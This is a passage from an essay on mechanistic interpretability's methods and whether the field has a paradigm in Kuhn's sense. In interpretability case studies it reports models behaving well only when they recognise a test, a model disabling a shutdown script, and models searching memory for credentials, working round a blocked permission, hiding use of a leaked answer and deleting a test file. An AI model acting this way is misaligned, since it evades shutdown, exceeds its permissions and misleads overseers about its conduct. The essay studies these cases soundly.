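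The Karvonen team trained more than 200 SAEs for the comparison. Matryoshka SAEs have nested dictionaries, so the first latents must reconstruct the activation without the later ones. They did slightly worse on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity but much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with size. The rankings therefore help someone choose an SAE only once they have decided what to use it for.

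MIB and SAEBench give researchers common rules for scoring methods, which is real progress on Kuhn's third test. But EAP-IG and RelP have both done well on MIB's circuit track, and Li and Subramani found that the two methods produced quite different circuits for the same tasks. Rankings could therefore become completely stable even if the top methods never find the same circuit.

### Common tools

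Newcomers learn from much the same materials. They can use TransformerLens, a free software library for saving and altering activations, and take ARENA, a course with exercises on circuits and SAEs. They can also use published SAEs instead of training their own. Google DeepMind released hundreds for its Gemma 2 models in 2024 under the name Gemma Scope, and the research group EleutherAI released a set for Llama 3 8B. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets anyone look up a latent, read the texts that activate it, and test it on new text.

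These tools make results easier to check, and Kuhn thought students learn to recognise a good solution through shared exercises. One drawback, Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, is that popular guides often start their history of language-model interpretability in 2021 or 2022. These guides omit the probing research that had already worked through the need for baselines and causal tests. Textbooks in mature sciences also leave out a lot of history, but mostly work that the field has replaced.

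Sharing SAEs can also make agreement look stronger than it is. If ten groups study Gemma 2 with the same released SAE, all ten will find the same latents, including any that wouldn't have appeared after training with a different random seed.

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia, jointly described their work reproducing and extending attribution graphs on open models. This unusual cooperation between competitors showed that people outside Anthropic could build the graphs and get informative results, even though they could not repeat the original experiments on Claude. But the groups all used the same family of methods, and Goodfire's results suggest that even these may not always produce consistent findings.

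Researchers have also worked together to list what they don't know. Lindsey and Batson of Anthropic, Nanda and Conmy of Google DeepMind, and academics such as Geiger, Bau and Tegmark all helped write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The older schools of electricity could hardly have written such a list together, since they disagreed about which effects needed explaining. But researchers can agree that a problem is open without agreeing on how to recognise a solution, and by the end of 2025 some of these people were arguing in public about which problems to work on.

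### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In late November 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead work directly on problems that bear on the safety of future AI systems, and measure progress with *proxy tasks*, which have a checkable result and stand in for a goal that nobody can test yet.

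The team's leading example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0 per cent on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a vector for test awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. SAEs did no better than this simple technique. On the pragmatic view, the experiment succeeded because it repaired a broken safety test, even though it didn't explain how the model recognises tests.

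The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, which may mean not looking inside the model at all. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown instruction did, the model always complied.

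The best argument for this programme is that researchers can easily fool themselves without an outside test. The team spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction and sparsity of SAEs. Perfect reconstruction would have been a clear success, but nobody could say how much a smaller error mattered, so better scores did not show whether SAEs were useful. Testing them on practical tasks was more informative. For example, the team had predicted that probes built on sparse latents would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false.

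Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, who leads the team, reports Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* replies directly to this pessimism. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his personal opinion. He wants to understand networks fully, and compares this to using a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect everything in a faulty program and discover wrong assumptions that would otherwise never have come up. Printing out a few values at a time can give the programmer a misleading picture.

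His stronger argument is that understanding why a fix works may help with future models. A fix that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning, and someone who knows why it worked has a better chance of telling when the reason no longer applies. If future systems differ greatly from current ones, researchers may learn little about them from passing a proxy task today, whereas an explanation might still apply.

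Gao thinks ambitious work can be tested, and he proposes two kinds of test. To test an account of features, researchers could write an explanation of when each one is active, simulate the activations from the explanations alone, and see whether the model still performs with the simulated values. To test a circuit, they could use *causal scrubbing*, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap shouldn't matter. He says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests available, so researchers have to use weaker ones and gradually tighten them.

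As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's recent circuits with the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The attention heads in the IOI circuit have 1,664 channels in total. Gao's team explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and its circuits still work under a slightly harsher ablation. But his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while Wang and colleagues studied an existing one. Gao admits that this makes the comparison harder, and thinks researchers could probably extend the technique to existing models.

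The ambitious and pragmatic programmes have both drawn serious criticism. One reply to Gao argues that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in their head, and that even approximate explanations are unreliable because networks compensate for damage. It adds that if the ambitious programme settles for approximate explanations, it isn't clear how it differs from the pragmatic one. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that competing on tasks will gradually lead the pragmatic programme away from understanding models. Its reasoning is that interpretability methods require a lot of resources and are compared with methods that don't examine a model's internals, so the ones that survive will be those that improved a score, whether or not they explained anything.

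The dispute affects which results count, whereas Dalton's chemists could at least accept each other's analyses. The DeepMind team leaves toy models and tiny language models, including GPT-2 small, off its list of reliably useful things to study because their quirks may not generalise, and it holds projects on them to a higher standard. Yet the IOI circuit comes from GPT-2 small, and the work on modular addition and superposition used toy networks. Gao hopes for a fully interpretable GPT-1, an even older model, as a step towards an interpretable GPT-2. A complete explanation of GPT-1 would be a major success by his standard, but the DeepMind team would still require a convincing link to a safety problem.

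The two sides are closer than their essays' titles suggest, and Nanda commented on a draft of Gao's essay. DeepMind's researchers welcome any complicated method that does best on a proxy task, and they count testing an explanation's prediction as such a task. They also concede that undirected research may produce rarer but larger successes, and think some of the field should do it. So the disagreement is largely about where to put effort, which is normal in a mature science, but it becomes one about standards whenever someone has to judge a result from a small model.

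### Probes, latents and verbalisers on one model

Anthropic investigated early versions of Claude Mythos Preview using several methods side by side, including SAEs, probes, and steering vectors for emotions and personality traits. The newest method was the *activation verbaliser*, a language model trained to describe the content of a single activation in words. Anthropic reported the results in the model's 2026 system card, a long safety report that accompanies a release.

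In several episodes of misbehaviour, the researchers applied an SAE and the verbaliser to the same transcript:

| What the model did | Active SAE latents | Verbaliser's description |
|---|---|---|
| Searched a running program's memory for login credentials | Security risks, unsafe code | Extracting secrets, "risky" |
| Planned a way round a blocked permissions setting | Evasion, secrecy, policy violation | A legitimate way to do the task |
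| Used an answer it had seen by accident, and hid this | Cheating, avoiding suspicion | Keeping plausible deniability |
| Deleted a test file it wasn't supposed to modify | Knowing rule-breaking | Worry about a grader |

The methods clearly agree in the first and third rows, but two methods that did little more than summarise the transcript would have agreed as well. In one episode the transcript shows the model searching memory, and in the other it shows the model reasoning about making its answer look plausible. It would be more informative to know how often the methods agree about something that isn't in the transcript.

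In the second episode, the text didn't mention concealment, but latents for secrecy were active while the verbaliser's output described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic suggests that the latents track the model getting round a check, and that the verbaliser's output shows the model doesn't regard this as wrong. This explanation may well be right, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing both results. They could test it by changing the latents and the supposed judgement of legitimacy separately, and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

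The last episode contains an unresolved conflict between the verbaliser and the SAE. The verbaliser described thoughts about a grader at roughly 10 per cent of the tokens, but the SAE showed no sign of them and the model never mentioned grading. The researchers trusted the verbaliser because the theme came up so often, and suspected that their SAE was too small to have learned the relevant latent. This is plausible, because SAEs do miss things. However, the model's instructions had mentioned a reward for passing tests, which might have led a verbaliser that tends to fill in details to add a grader. The researchers didn't test whether the supposed thoughts about graders affected what the model did.

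They compared the verbaliser with a probe on a different question, whether the model privately recognised that it was being tested. They built the probe from the difference between average activations on prompts that described a situation as a test and on matched prompts that didn't. Its output was noisy and "only weakly correlated" with the verbaliser's results. They presented four transcripts that both methods had flagged and said the agreement made them more confident in these cases.

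Four cases can't show much when the overall correlation is weak. Suppose the probe flags the strongest 5 per cent of the model's turns and the verbaliser flags 7 per cent. Even if the two were unrelated, both would flag the same 35 turns in every 10,000, and a researcher could easily pick four convincing examples. A control provides better evidence for the verbaliser, which found signs of test awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's internal use of the model, compared with several per cent of turns in safety tests. This shows that the verbaliser distinguishes the two settings, but not whether it does so by reading the model's beliefs or by detecting that a scenario looks artificial.

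When the researchers weakened the latent for unsafe code in the credentials episode, the model went back to ordinary ways of doing the task. Strengthening the latent also reduced the search for credentials, because the model refused to continue more often. The researchers think the latent represents both the dangerous action and the fact that it is bad, so strengthening it enough triggers a refusal. Even if a label fits every text where a latent is active, it may not be enough to predict the direction of the latent's effect.

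The researchers in this investigation move freely between methods, treat agreement between methods as support, and report disagreements openly, so they don't behave like rival schools. But they have no rule for deciding which method to believe when two differ.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explained how the verbaliser learns. Training uses three copies of one language model:

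1. The first copy stays fixed and supplies an activation.
2. The second, the verbaliser, turns the activation into a written explanation.
3. The third, the *reconstructor*, turns the explanation back into an activation.

The closer the reconstruction is to the original activation, the better the score. The second and third copies train together to improve it.

This is the same basic test that an SAE has to pass, with a paragraph of text in place of a list of coefficients. It has the same weakness, since an accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the network uses what the text describes. The score also depends on what the reconstructor can do with an explanation, and a person may not understand it in the same way. In one of Anthropic's examples, the explanation quotes a phrase about a white jacket that isn't in the original text. A reader can catch that by checking the text, but an invented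 claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic advises looking for recurring themes and confirming them with other methods.

A blind test gives some reason to think the explanations are useful. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that made it do odd things, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors then had to work out the motivation without seeing the data that instilled it. Those with the new method succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, while those without it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Most attempts still failed, but unlike the Mythos episodes, this test had a known right answer.

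### The Jacobian lens

Two months later, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, a tool that needs less compute. It estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to use, immediately or later in the text.

It improves on the *logit lens*, an older method that takes an activation from the middle of a model and applies the final step, the one that turns vectors into scores for tokens, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works fairly well near the end of the model. It works badly earlier on, because later layers can move information to different directions. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by measuring how small changes to an activation affect the final layer:

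$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The derivative is a matrix of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final activation at position $t'$ for a small change in one coordinate at layer $\ell$ and an earlier or equal position $t$. The average runs over positions and 1,000 prompts. If the model scores a token by comparing the final activation with a vector $u$, then

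$$v = J_\ell^{\mathsf T}u$$

is that token's direction at layer $\ell$. (Both formulas leave aside a rescaling step.) A small push $\delta$ changes the token's score by about $v\cdot\delta$ on average, so pushing along $v$ raises it fastest.

For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, the remaining layers swap them, and the model scores "red" by the first coordinate of the result. The logit lens would wrongly read "red" from the first coordinate of the earlier activation, while the Jacobian lens would read it from the second.

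One question asks for the colour of Mars without naming the planet. In successive layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gives only "Mars" and "red", and the tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, gives only "red". On multi-step questions of this kind, removing a direction found with the Jacobian lens changed the model's output about twice as much as removing one found with either of the other lenses.

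Gurnee and colleagues argue that Jacobian-lens directions have a special role. They split each concept vector into a part made from up to 16 of these directions and a remainder. The Jacobian-lens part held only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, while they swapped its choice for another. Swapping the Jacobian-lens part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder at the same strength.

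That is strong evidence about what the model can report, but weaker evidence about the rest of its processing. Gurnee and colleagues list several limits of the lens. Each direction stands for a single token, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions in a text that a model reads) shows up as two separate words. The lens lists concepts without showing how they relate, gives mostly noise in the first third of the model, and sometimes returns words nobody can interpret. It also doesn't explain how a concept got there, which researchers study with circuit analysis.

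### One more instrument or a common one?

The lens can be applied to any direction in activation space, so it could connect the other methods. The same matrix could translate a probe's $w$, an SAE latent and a steering vector into lists of words. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) already applies the lens to directions for a model's persona, rewriting them as short sums of Jacobian-lens directions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses the lens to compare language models with vision models, and reports that they approximately agree after a rotation.

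Two methods can produce similar word lists without having found the same thing. Suppose a probe and a latent, each of length one, share an identical component in the space that the lens reads. This component accounts for 7 per cent of each one's squared length, and their remaining components are perpendicular. The lens would give the same words for both, but their cosine similarity would be only 0.07, and intervening along one might have quite different effects from intervening along the other. The lens translates only the part of each direction that bears on what the model might output, which is useful but well short of the full translation in Kuhn's fifth test.

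Its quick uptake is also ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues released their code and put a version on Neuronpedia, and *J-Space*, an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. But Saphra and Wiegreffe noted in 2024 that work from Anthropic often becomes the field's next focus, as SAEs did, so Masterman's warning about fashion applies here.

There is little sign so far that the new tools are dividing researchers into schools with incompatible views of the subject. Gurnee and colleagues describe their tool as complementary to the others, and one of them, Subhash Kantamneni, had earlier used different tools in work on both the helix account of addition and the tests of SAE probes.

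Researchers also share the puzzle of how to tell whether a model is aware of being tested. They have looked for this awareness with probes, verbalisers and the Jacobian lens, which sometimes returns "fake" or "fictional" during safety tests. A useful next step would be to run all three on the same transcripts, including realistic tests and real requests that merely look staged, and to use each to predict which turns will change when researchers suppress the awareness. The tools for this experiment already exist, and most are public.

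## Is the field before its first paradigm, or in crisis?

Researchers who disagree about toy models and proxy tasks also disagree about what stage their field has reached, and several have described that stage in Kuhn's terms. Some think the field has yet to find a paradigm, while others think it has one that is breaking down. Both groups can cite the same facts, such as the long argument over what a feature is.

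Kuhn wrote in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that research during a crisis looks very much like research before a paradigm, except that the disagreement is smaller and better defined. So the diagnosis depends on how much the people in the dispute still take for granted.

### Before the first paradigm

In *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on circuits in image models, Chris Olah and colleagues cited Kuhn and called interpretability pre-paradigmatic, because researchers had no shared way to evaluate one another's work. They suggested borrowing the standards of natural science by treating a network somewhat like an organism and making claims about it that experiments could refute.

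By 2024 the field had several ideas that might serve as a paradigm, so the argument became one about their quality. A good candidate should be well supported, apply widely and tell people what to do next. People who think the field still lacks one can find something missing from each of these:

- The additive form of the transformer is exact mathematics and applies to nearly every current language model. But it describes a model as products of large matrices, which is too low a level for most questions about behaviour. A complete list of the chemical reactions in a dog wouldn't tell anyone whether it was hungry.
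- The idea that networks represent features as directions fits many results, but it rarely says in advance which properties will turn out that way. Nobody could have deduced from it that linear probes on Othello-GPT would fail for "black" and succeed for "mine".
- Superposition has suggested plenty of work, including SAEs. However, there are other possible reasons why a neuron responds to several unrelated things.

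Franklin's theory of electricity was less exact than the mathematics of transformers, but researchers could use it to decide what to measure and to recognise a wrong answer.

In the Postscript, Kuhn decided that every school has a paradigm, so "pre-paradigmatic" has to mean that a field has no paradigm good enough for people across it to solve puzzles with. This is a more modest and more plausible claim than that researchers have no paradigm at all. The work on modular addition shows that a small group can have a paradigm good enough to solve puzzles with while the wider field doesn't.

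### Sharkey's two waves

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher at Goodfire, argues that the field has had a paradigm from the start, inherited from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, which models thought with networks of simple units. That paradigm already included the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that the same neurons can hold several representations at once.

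He finds the same continuity in the methods. Looking up the texts that most activate a latent is roughly the method David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used in 1959 to show that particular neurons had specialised functions. Ablation resembles burning or cooling part of a brain. Even the standards for a publishable result are similar. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in an image model in 2021.

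Within this inherited paradigm, Sharkey sees smaller ones, which he calls waves. In one, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers studied neurons in image classifiers. Many people in machine learning doubted that there was any interesting structure to find, so just documenting some was a contribution. But researchers had trouble with neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which neuroscientists had known about for perhaps two decades under the name "mixed selectivity".

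A second wave began in 2022, when *Toy Models of Superposition* offered an explanation, and SAEs soon provided a method. Early on, the sparsity penalty pushed SAE coefficients too low, a problem called shrinkage, and several teams redesigned the SAE to fix it. This is a good example of normal science because researchers doubted the tool but not the question they were using it to study.

Other problems have lasted. Sharkey lists these anomalies:

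- Researchers have no satisfactory definition of a feature.
- They have no general way to identify a feature with several dimensions, or to say where it ends.
- The theory doesn't explain why features have the geometric arrangement they do.
- Small dictionaries miss features, and the features in large dictionaries aren't atomic.
- Latents split and absorb one another, which suggests that sparsity is the wrong thing to optimise.
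- It is unclear what it means for a representation to span several layers or attention heads.
- SAEs have had mixed results on practical tasks.

He thinks a crisis began in 2025, and that the final trigger was a Google DeepMind report that found SAE probes did worse than ordinary ones.

Only some of these are anomalies in Kuhn's sense, which requires a theory to have led people to expect something else. Many researchers expected larger dictionaries to eventually yield features that couldn't be broken down further, and DeepMind's team expected SAE probes to cope better with unfamiliar data. But the lack of a definition of "feature" is a gap in the field's foundations rather than a failed prediction, and people could have made the same complaint about "electricity" in 1740. So Sharkey's list partly supports the view he rejects, that the field is still before its first paradigm.

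Anomalies can also turn back into ordinary puzzles. Peng and colleagues later traced much of the apparent splitting in their SAEs to a sparsity limit that was too tight.

### An inherited paradigm may not be a mature one

Kuhn's own main example of an immature science raises a problem for the argument from inheritance. He noted that nearly all the rival theories of electricity before Franklin drew on the mechanical philosophy, which explained effects by the motion and contact of particles. He considered the study of electricity immature even though it had inherited a paradigm. The test is whether the inherited ideas let researchers settle their own problems. Sharkey says that computational neuroscience hasn't made a great deal of progress, so borrowing from it is odd evidence that mechanistic interpretability is mature.

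He also concedes that whether interpretability belongs to neuroscience or to machine learning is fairly subjective, and that as a part of machine learning it "could very validly be said to be pre-paradigmatic". In machine learning, interpretability researchers have had to fight for recognition and to establish an agreed set of facts and practices.

Deciding whether the field is before its first paradigm or in crisis is less subjective if we follow Kuhn's advice and identify the community first. The two groups in Saphra and Wiegreffe's history meet at machine-learning and language-processing conferences. If the people at those conferences are the community, Sharkey's concession matters more than his main argument.

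A commenter with a background in neuroscience doubted this account of where the field's ideas came from. The commenter argued that the borrowed ideas mostly date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and AI were less separate, and that researchers in nearly every experimental science switch off parts of a system to see what happens.

Adam Shai, another commenter, asked why decomposing a network's parameters, which Sharkey proposes as the way forward, should be so different from decomposing its activations. He rewrote some of Sharkey's claims as an advertisement for "Activation Decomposition", which Shai didn't consider a new paradigm. Sharkey replied that he hadn't called his own approach a paradigm, or even a wave. He said it keeps most of the current ideas because it is meant to solve their anomalies, but he expects it to make words like "feature" and "circuit" less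 confusing.

Shai also asked what working researchers should do differently if the field does have a paradigm. Sharkey wasn't sure they should do anything differently. He would once have told people to read more neuroscience, but he now thinks interpretability itself is a better source of relevant ideas.

A third commenter, TsviBT, asked what word should replace "pre-paradigmatic" for a field with no satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. Someone who had argued in 2024 that the field was in this state suggested just saying it "lacks good paradigms". TsviBT wanted a proper term because the condition affects how people should do research and build the field, but the other commenter couldn't see what a term would add. Masterman's term, multiple-paradigm science, would add the idea that real progress can be made within each technique.

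### Writing the weights as a sum

Sharkey's candidate for a third wave is *parameter decomposition*. It breaks down the weights that carry out a computation, instead of the resulting activations that an SAE breaks down. Its supporters treat mechanisms as basic and define a feature as a property of the input that activates a mechanism.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three conditions for a good decomposition:

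- *Faithful*: the components add up to the network's weights. (This is stricter than the faithfulness of a circuit, which only has to reproduce behaviour.)
- *Minimal*: the network needs as few components as possible for any one input.
- *Simple*: each component does as little as possible. One measure is its rank, the number of independent directions in its output.

A tiny example shows why all three are necessary. Suppose a network is a single matrix, and its only inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), for which it outputs (2, 1) and (1, 2). Here are two ways to split it:

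$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{A} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}}_{B} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}}_{C} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}}_{D}$$

Both splits are faithful, and all four components have rank one. But on the input (1, 0), $B$ outputs zero, so the network needs only $A$. With the other split it needs both components, because $C$ outputs (1.5, 1.5) and $D$ outputs (0.5, −0.5). The split into $A$ and $B$ is therefore better. Leaving the matrix whole would also use one component per input, but that component would have rank two, so it fails on simplicity.

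If the inputs were (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead, the preference would reverse, because $D$ outputs zero on (1, 1) and $C$ outputs zero on (1, −1). The best decomposition therefore depends on the data as well as the weights.

One can still cheat by inventing a component for each input:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix}2&5\\1&2.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\6&2\end{pmatrix}$$

$Q$ alone gives the right output for (1, 0), and $R$ alone gives the right output for (0, 1). They don't add up to the original matrix, but a leftover component can supply the difference, and it seems unnecessary for any input. The result formally meets the conditions, but it is a lookup table with a separate component for each input.

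*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by requiring that the network still work when any combination of its unneeded components is removed, wholly or partly. On the input (1, 0), deleting the leftover component but keeping $R$ gives (2, 1) + (3, 6) = (5, 7), which is wrong, so the lookup table fails. The split into $A$ and $B$ passes because $B$ multiplies zero, however much of it remains.

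Nobody can test every combination of deleted components in a real network. VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition) instead trains a second network to predict which components each input needs. It then tries random deletions of the other components, along with deletions that an optimiser has chosen to do the most damage.

This rule still allows more than one answer when a network has a spare part. In the toy network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, two nodes are interchangeable, so a decomposition could mark either one as needed and the other as spare and still pass the test.

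### Results on language models

Braun and colleagues tested their method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, including one with features in superposition, and recovered the mechanisms with small errors. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sought the same properties with a training method that scaled better, but its experiments were also mostly on toy models.

The 2026 work was the first to decompose a complete language model. The model had four layers and 67 million weights, about half as many weights as GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues split the model's 24 main matrices into rank-one subcomponents. About 10,000 stayed in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token.

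Two of the results bear on Sharkey's anomalies. When the team varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, the number in use, under a stricter definition of "in use", stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders trained on the same model used nearly every extra latent. The stable count is good evidence against splitting, at least in a small model.

The other result is that a single pair of subcomponents, one for queries and one for keys, accounted for attention to recent tokens in several heads of the same layer. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed this attention in all of those heads. Someone who treated each head as a unit would have had to describe the same mechanism several times.

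The results also answer a commenter's objection to Sharkey's post, that researchers might end up with some components they could explain and a big one they couldn't. In this model, dropping the leftover component only raised prediction error from 2.71 to 2.72.

Other results are less encouraging. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents that each input supposedly needed, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. A search could also find ways of deleting supposedly unneeded subcomponents that ruined the output. The KL divergence from the original predictions (zero when two sets of predictions are identical) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320. The researchers don't think a decomposition should survive every such attack, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

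They also compared runs with different seeds. For each vector in one run they found the most similar vector in another, and averaged the similarities:

| What they compared across seeds | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions that subcomponents read from | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions that subcomponents write to | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Transcoders with ordinary training | 0.81 |
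| Transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is | 0.44 |

The figure for whole subcomponents is lower because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of the directions they read from multiplied by the similarity of the directions they write to. Training on the final output seems to account for much of the gap, since transcoders trained that way do about as badly. But a method meant to end a crisis over unstable units should produce more stable ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be a range of equally good decompositions rather than a single correct one. If they are right, SAEs can be defended in the same way.

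Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), a group outside Goodfire, have already produced a rival version in *Weights Read and Write Features*. Their method, ASPD, ties each weight component to a feature that it learns from activations at the same time. They applied it to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, and compared methods on one matrix from each of three models. A language model saw four texts on which a component was active and one on which a different component was active, and had to pick the odd one out, a task on which guessing would score 0.20.

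| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder, read as a parameter decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

VPD did no better than guessing on Gemma and barely better on Qwen. Cao and colleagues, who have a competing method, ran the test, and VPD needs a lot of tuning for each new model, so its developers might get better results. But nobody has yet shown that it works on a model with billions of weights.

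Their paper also strengthens Shai's objection. In their formulation, a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition, and on Qwen transcoders do about as well as their own method. If the existing tool is a special case of the new one, the move to parameter decomposition looks more like an extension than a revolution.

They also started from a familiar exemplar, looking in the weights of GPT-2 small for the parts of the IOI circuit, which handles sentences about Mary and John. In one S-inhibition head they found a pair of components that seemed to steer its attention. When they deleted the pair from the weights, the head's characteristic attention pattern largely disappeared. Researchers who study weights can evidently still use a 2022 result about attention heads.

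### A paradigm still forming

Another possible view is that the field is still assembling its paradigm, with much already in place and nothing collapsing. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi worked on one missing part, a definition of the field. They propose that an explanation belongs to the field if it concerns the network itself, refers to real things inside it, traces causes step by step and could turn out to be false. A probe's accuracy wouldn't qualify on its own, because it doesn't trace a cause.

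A definition like this could help people judge results, but Kuhn would have doubted that it could create a paradigm, because in his account paradigms come from worked examples.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026) calls mechanistic interpretability largely qualitative. That is fair for much of the work on features, although the account of modular addition predicts a network's scores quite precisely. But being qualitative doesn't show that a field lacks a paradigm. Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar was qualitative too, and Coulomb didn't publish his law of electrical force until the 1780s, more than thirty years later.

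### If Kuhn's stages don't fit

A healthy field may not need to end up with one paradigm, although all these diagnoses assume that it does. Biologists, for example, have carried on their research for decades with several definitions of a species. They often define it as a group of organisms that can breed with one another. That definition doesn't work for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing, so biologists classify them by genetic similarity or common descent.

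Interpretability might likewise keep both probes, to find what information is present, and circuits, to find what the network does with it. This defence of pluralism works only when the methods answer different questions. EAP-IG and RelP are both meant to identify the components that matter for the same task, so the defence doesn't cover their disagreement.

Imre Lakatos, who co-edited the 1970 volume on Kuhn, thought that science usually consists of competing *research programmes*. Each has a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, and a belt of lesser assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

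One of his examples is William Prout's 1815 idea that atomic weights are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight of about 35.5 contradicted it for a century, until chemists found that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37. A programme can therefore survive a serious anomaly for a long time and turn out to be partly right.

In Lakatos's terms, the hard core of SAE research is the assumption that activations are sparse sums of feature directions. By his standard, the programme's record is mixed. The surprising prediction that Peng and colleagues derived from that assumption held in some cases, while DeepMind's prediction about unfamiliar data mostly failed. Parameter decomposition has one clear success so far. Sharkey argued in 2025 that it could probably avoid splitting, and the experiment on the four-layer model supported him.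 Lakatos would have let both programmes continue and seen no need to decide whether the field was in crisis.

Interpretability may also be closer to engineering than to science. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics. On this view, SAE probes lost out in 2025 to a method that needed fewer resources, which is enough to explain why a team stopped making them without a theory of scientific crisis. This view fits DeepMind's pragmatic programme fairly well, but not the aims of people like Gao, who want to understand the whole network.

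### What each diagnosis predicts

The diagnoses are worth distinguishing only if they lead people to expect different things:

| Diagnosis | What it predicts that the others don't |
|---|---|
| No good paradigm yet | Solutions stay local until one achievement draws people away from several rival approaches |
| Crisis | Most people keep working with latents until a successor solves the anomalies, and then switch |
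| Still forming | Disputes shrink and measurements improve without anyone having to abandon the main ideas |
| Lasting pluralism | Several methods survive, and people agree on which to use for which question |
| Competing programmes | Groups with incompatible assumptions coexist for decades and gain or lose members through their predictions |
| Engineering | Methods rise and fall with their results on practical tasks, whether or not they explain anything |

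Kuhn thought that scientists don't give up a paradigm until they have another to replace it. DeepMind's team cut back its SAE research in March 2025 without a successor, and turned to practical tests and simpler methods. This counts against a crisis in Kuhn's sense and fits the engineering view better. Anthropic kept using SAE latents in its safety investigations, and other groups kept improving them.

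The size of the disagreement is less clear evidence either way. Researchers on all sides accept the same mathematics of transformers, run the same kinds of intervention and often study the same models. The electrical schools before Franklin had much less in common. But interpretability researchers disagree about the basic unit, and sometimes about which results count, so they share less than Dalton's chemists did.

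Parameter decomposition could provide a better test. Someone could apply it to addition in GPT-J, where researchers have evidence for both a helix and a set of heuristics. If the weight components showed how one produces the other, and people who now work with probes and latents began to model their own studies on the result, the field would have the kind of achievement that both Sharkey and those who call the field pre-paradigmatic are hoping for. They would still disagree about whether it was the first paradigm or the second.
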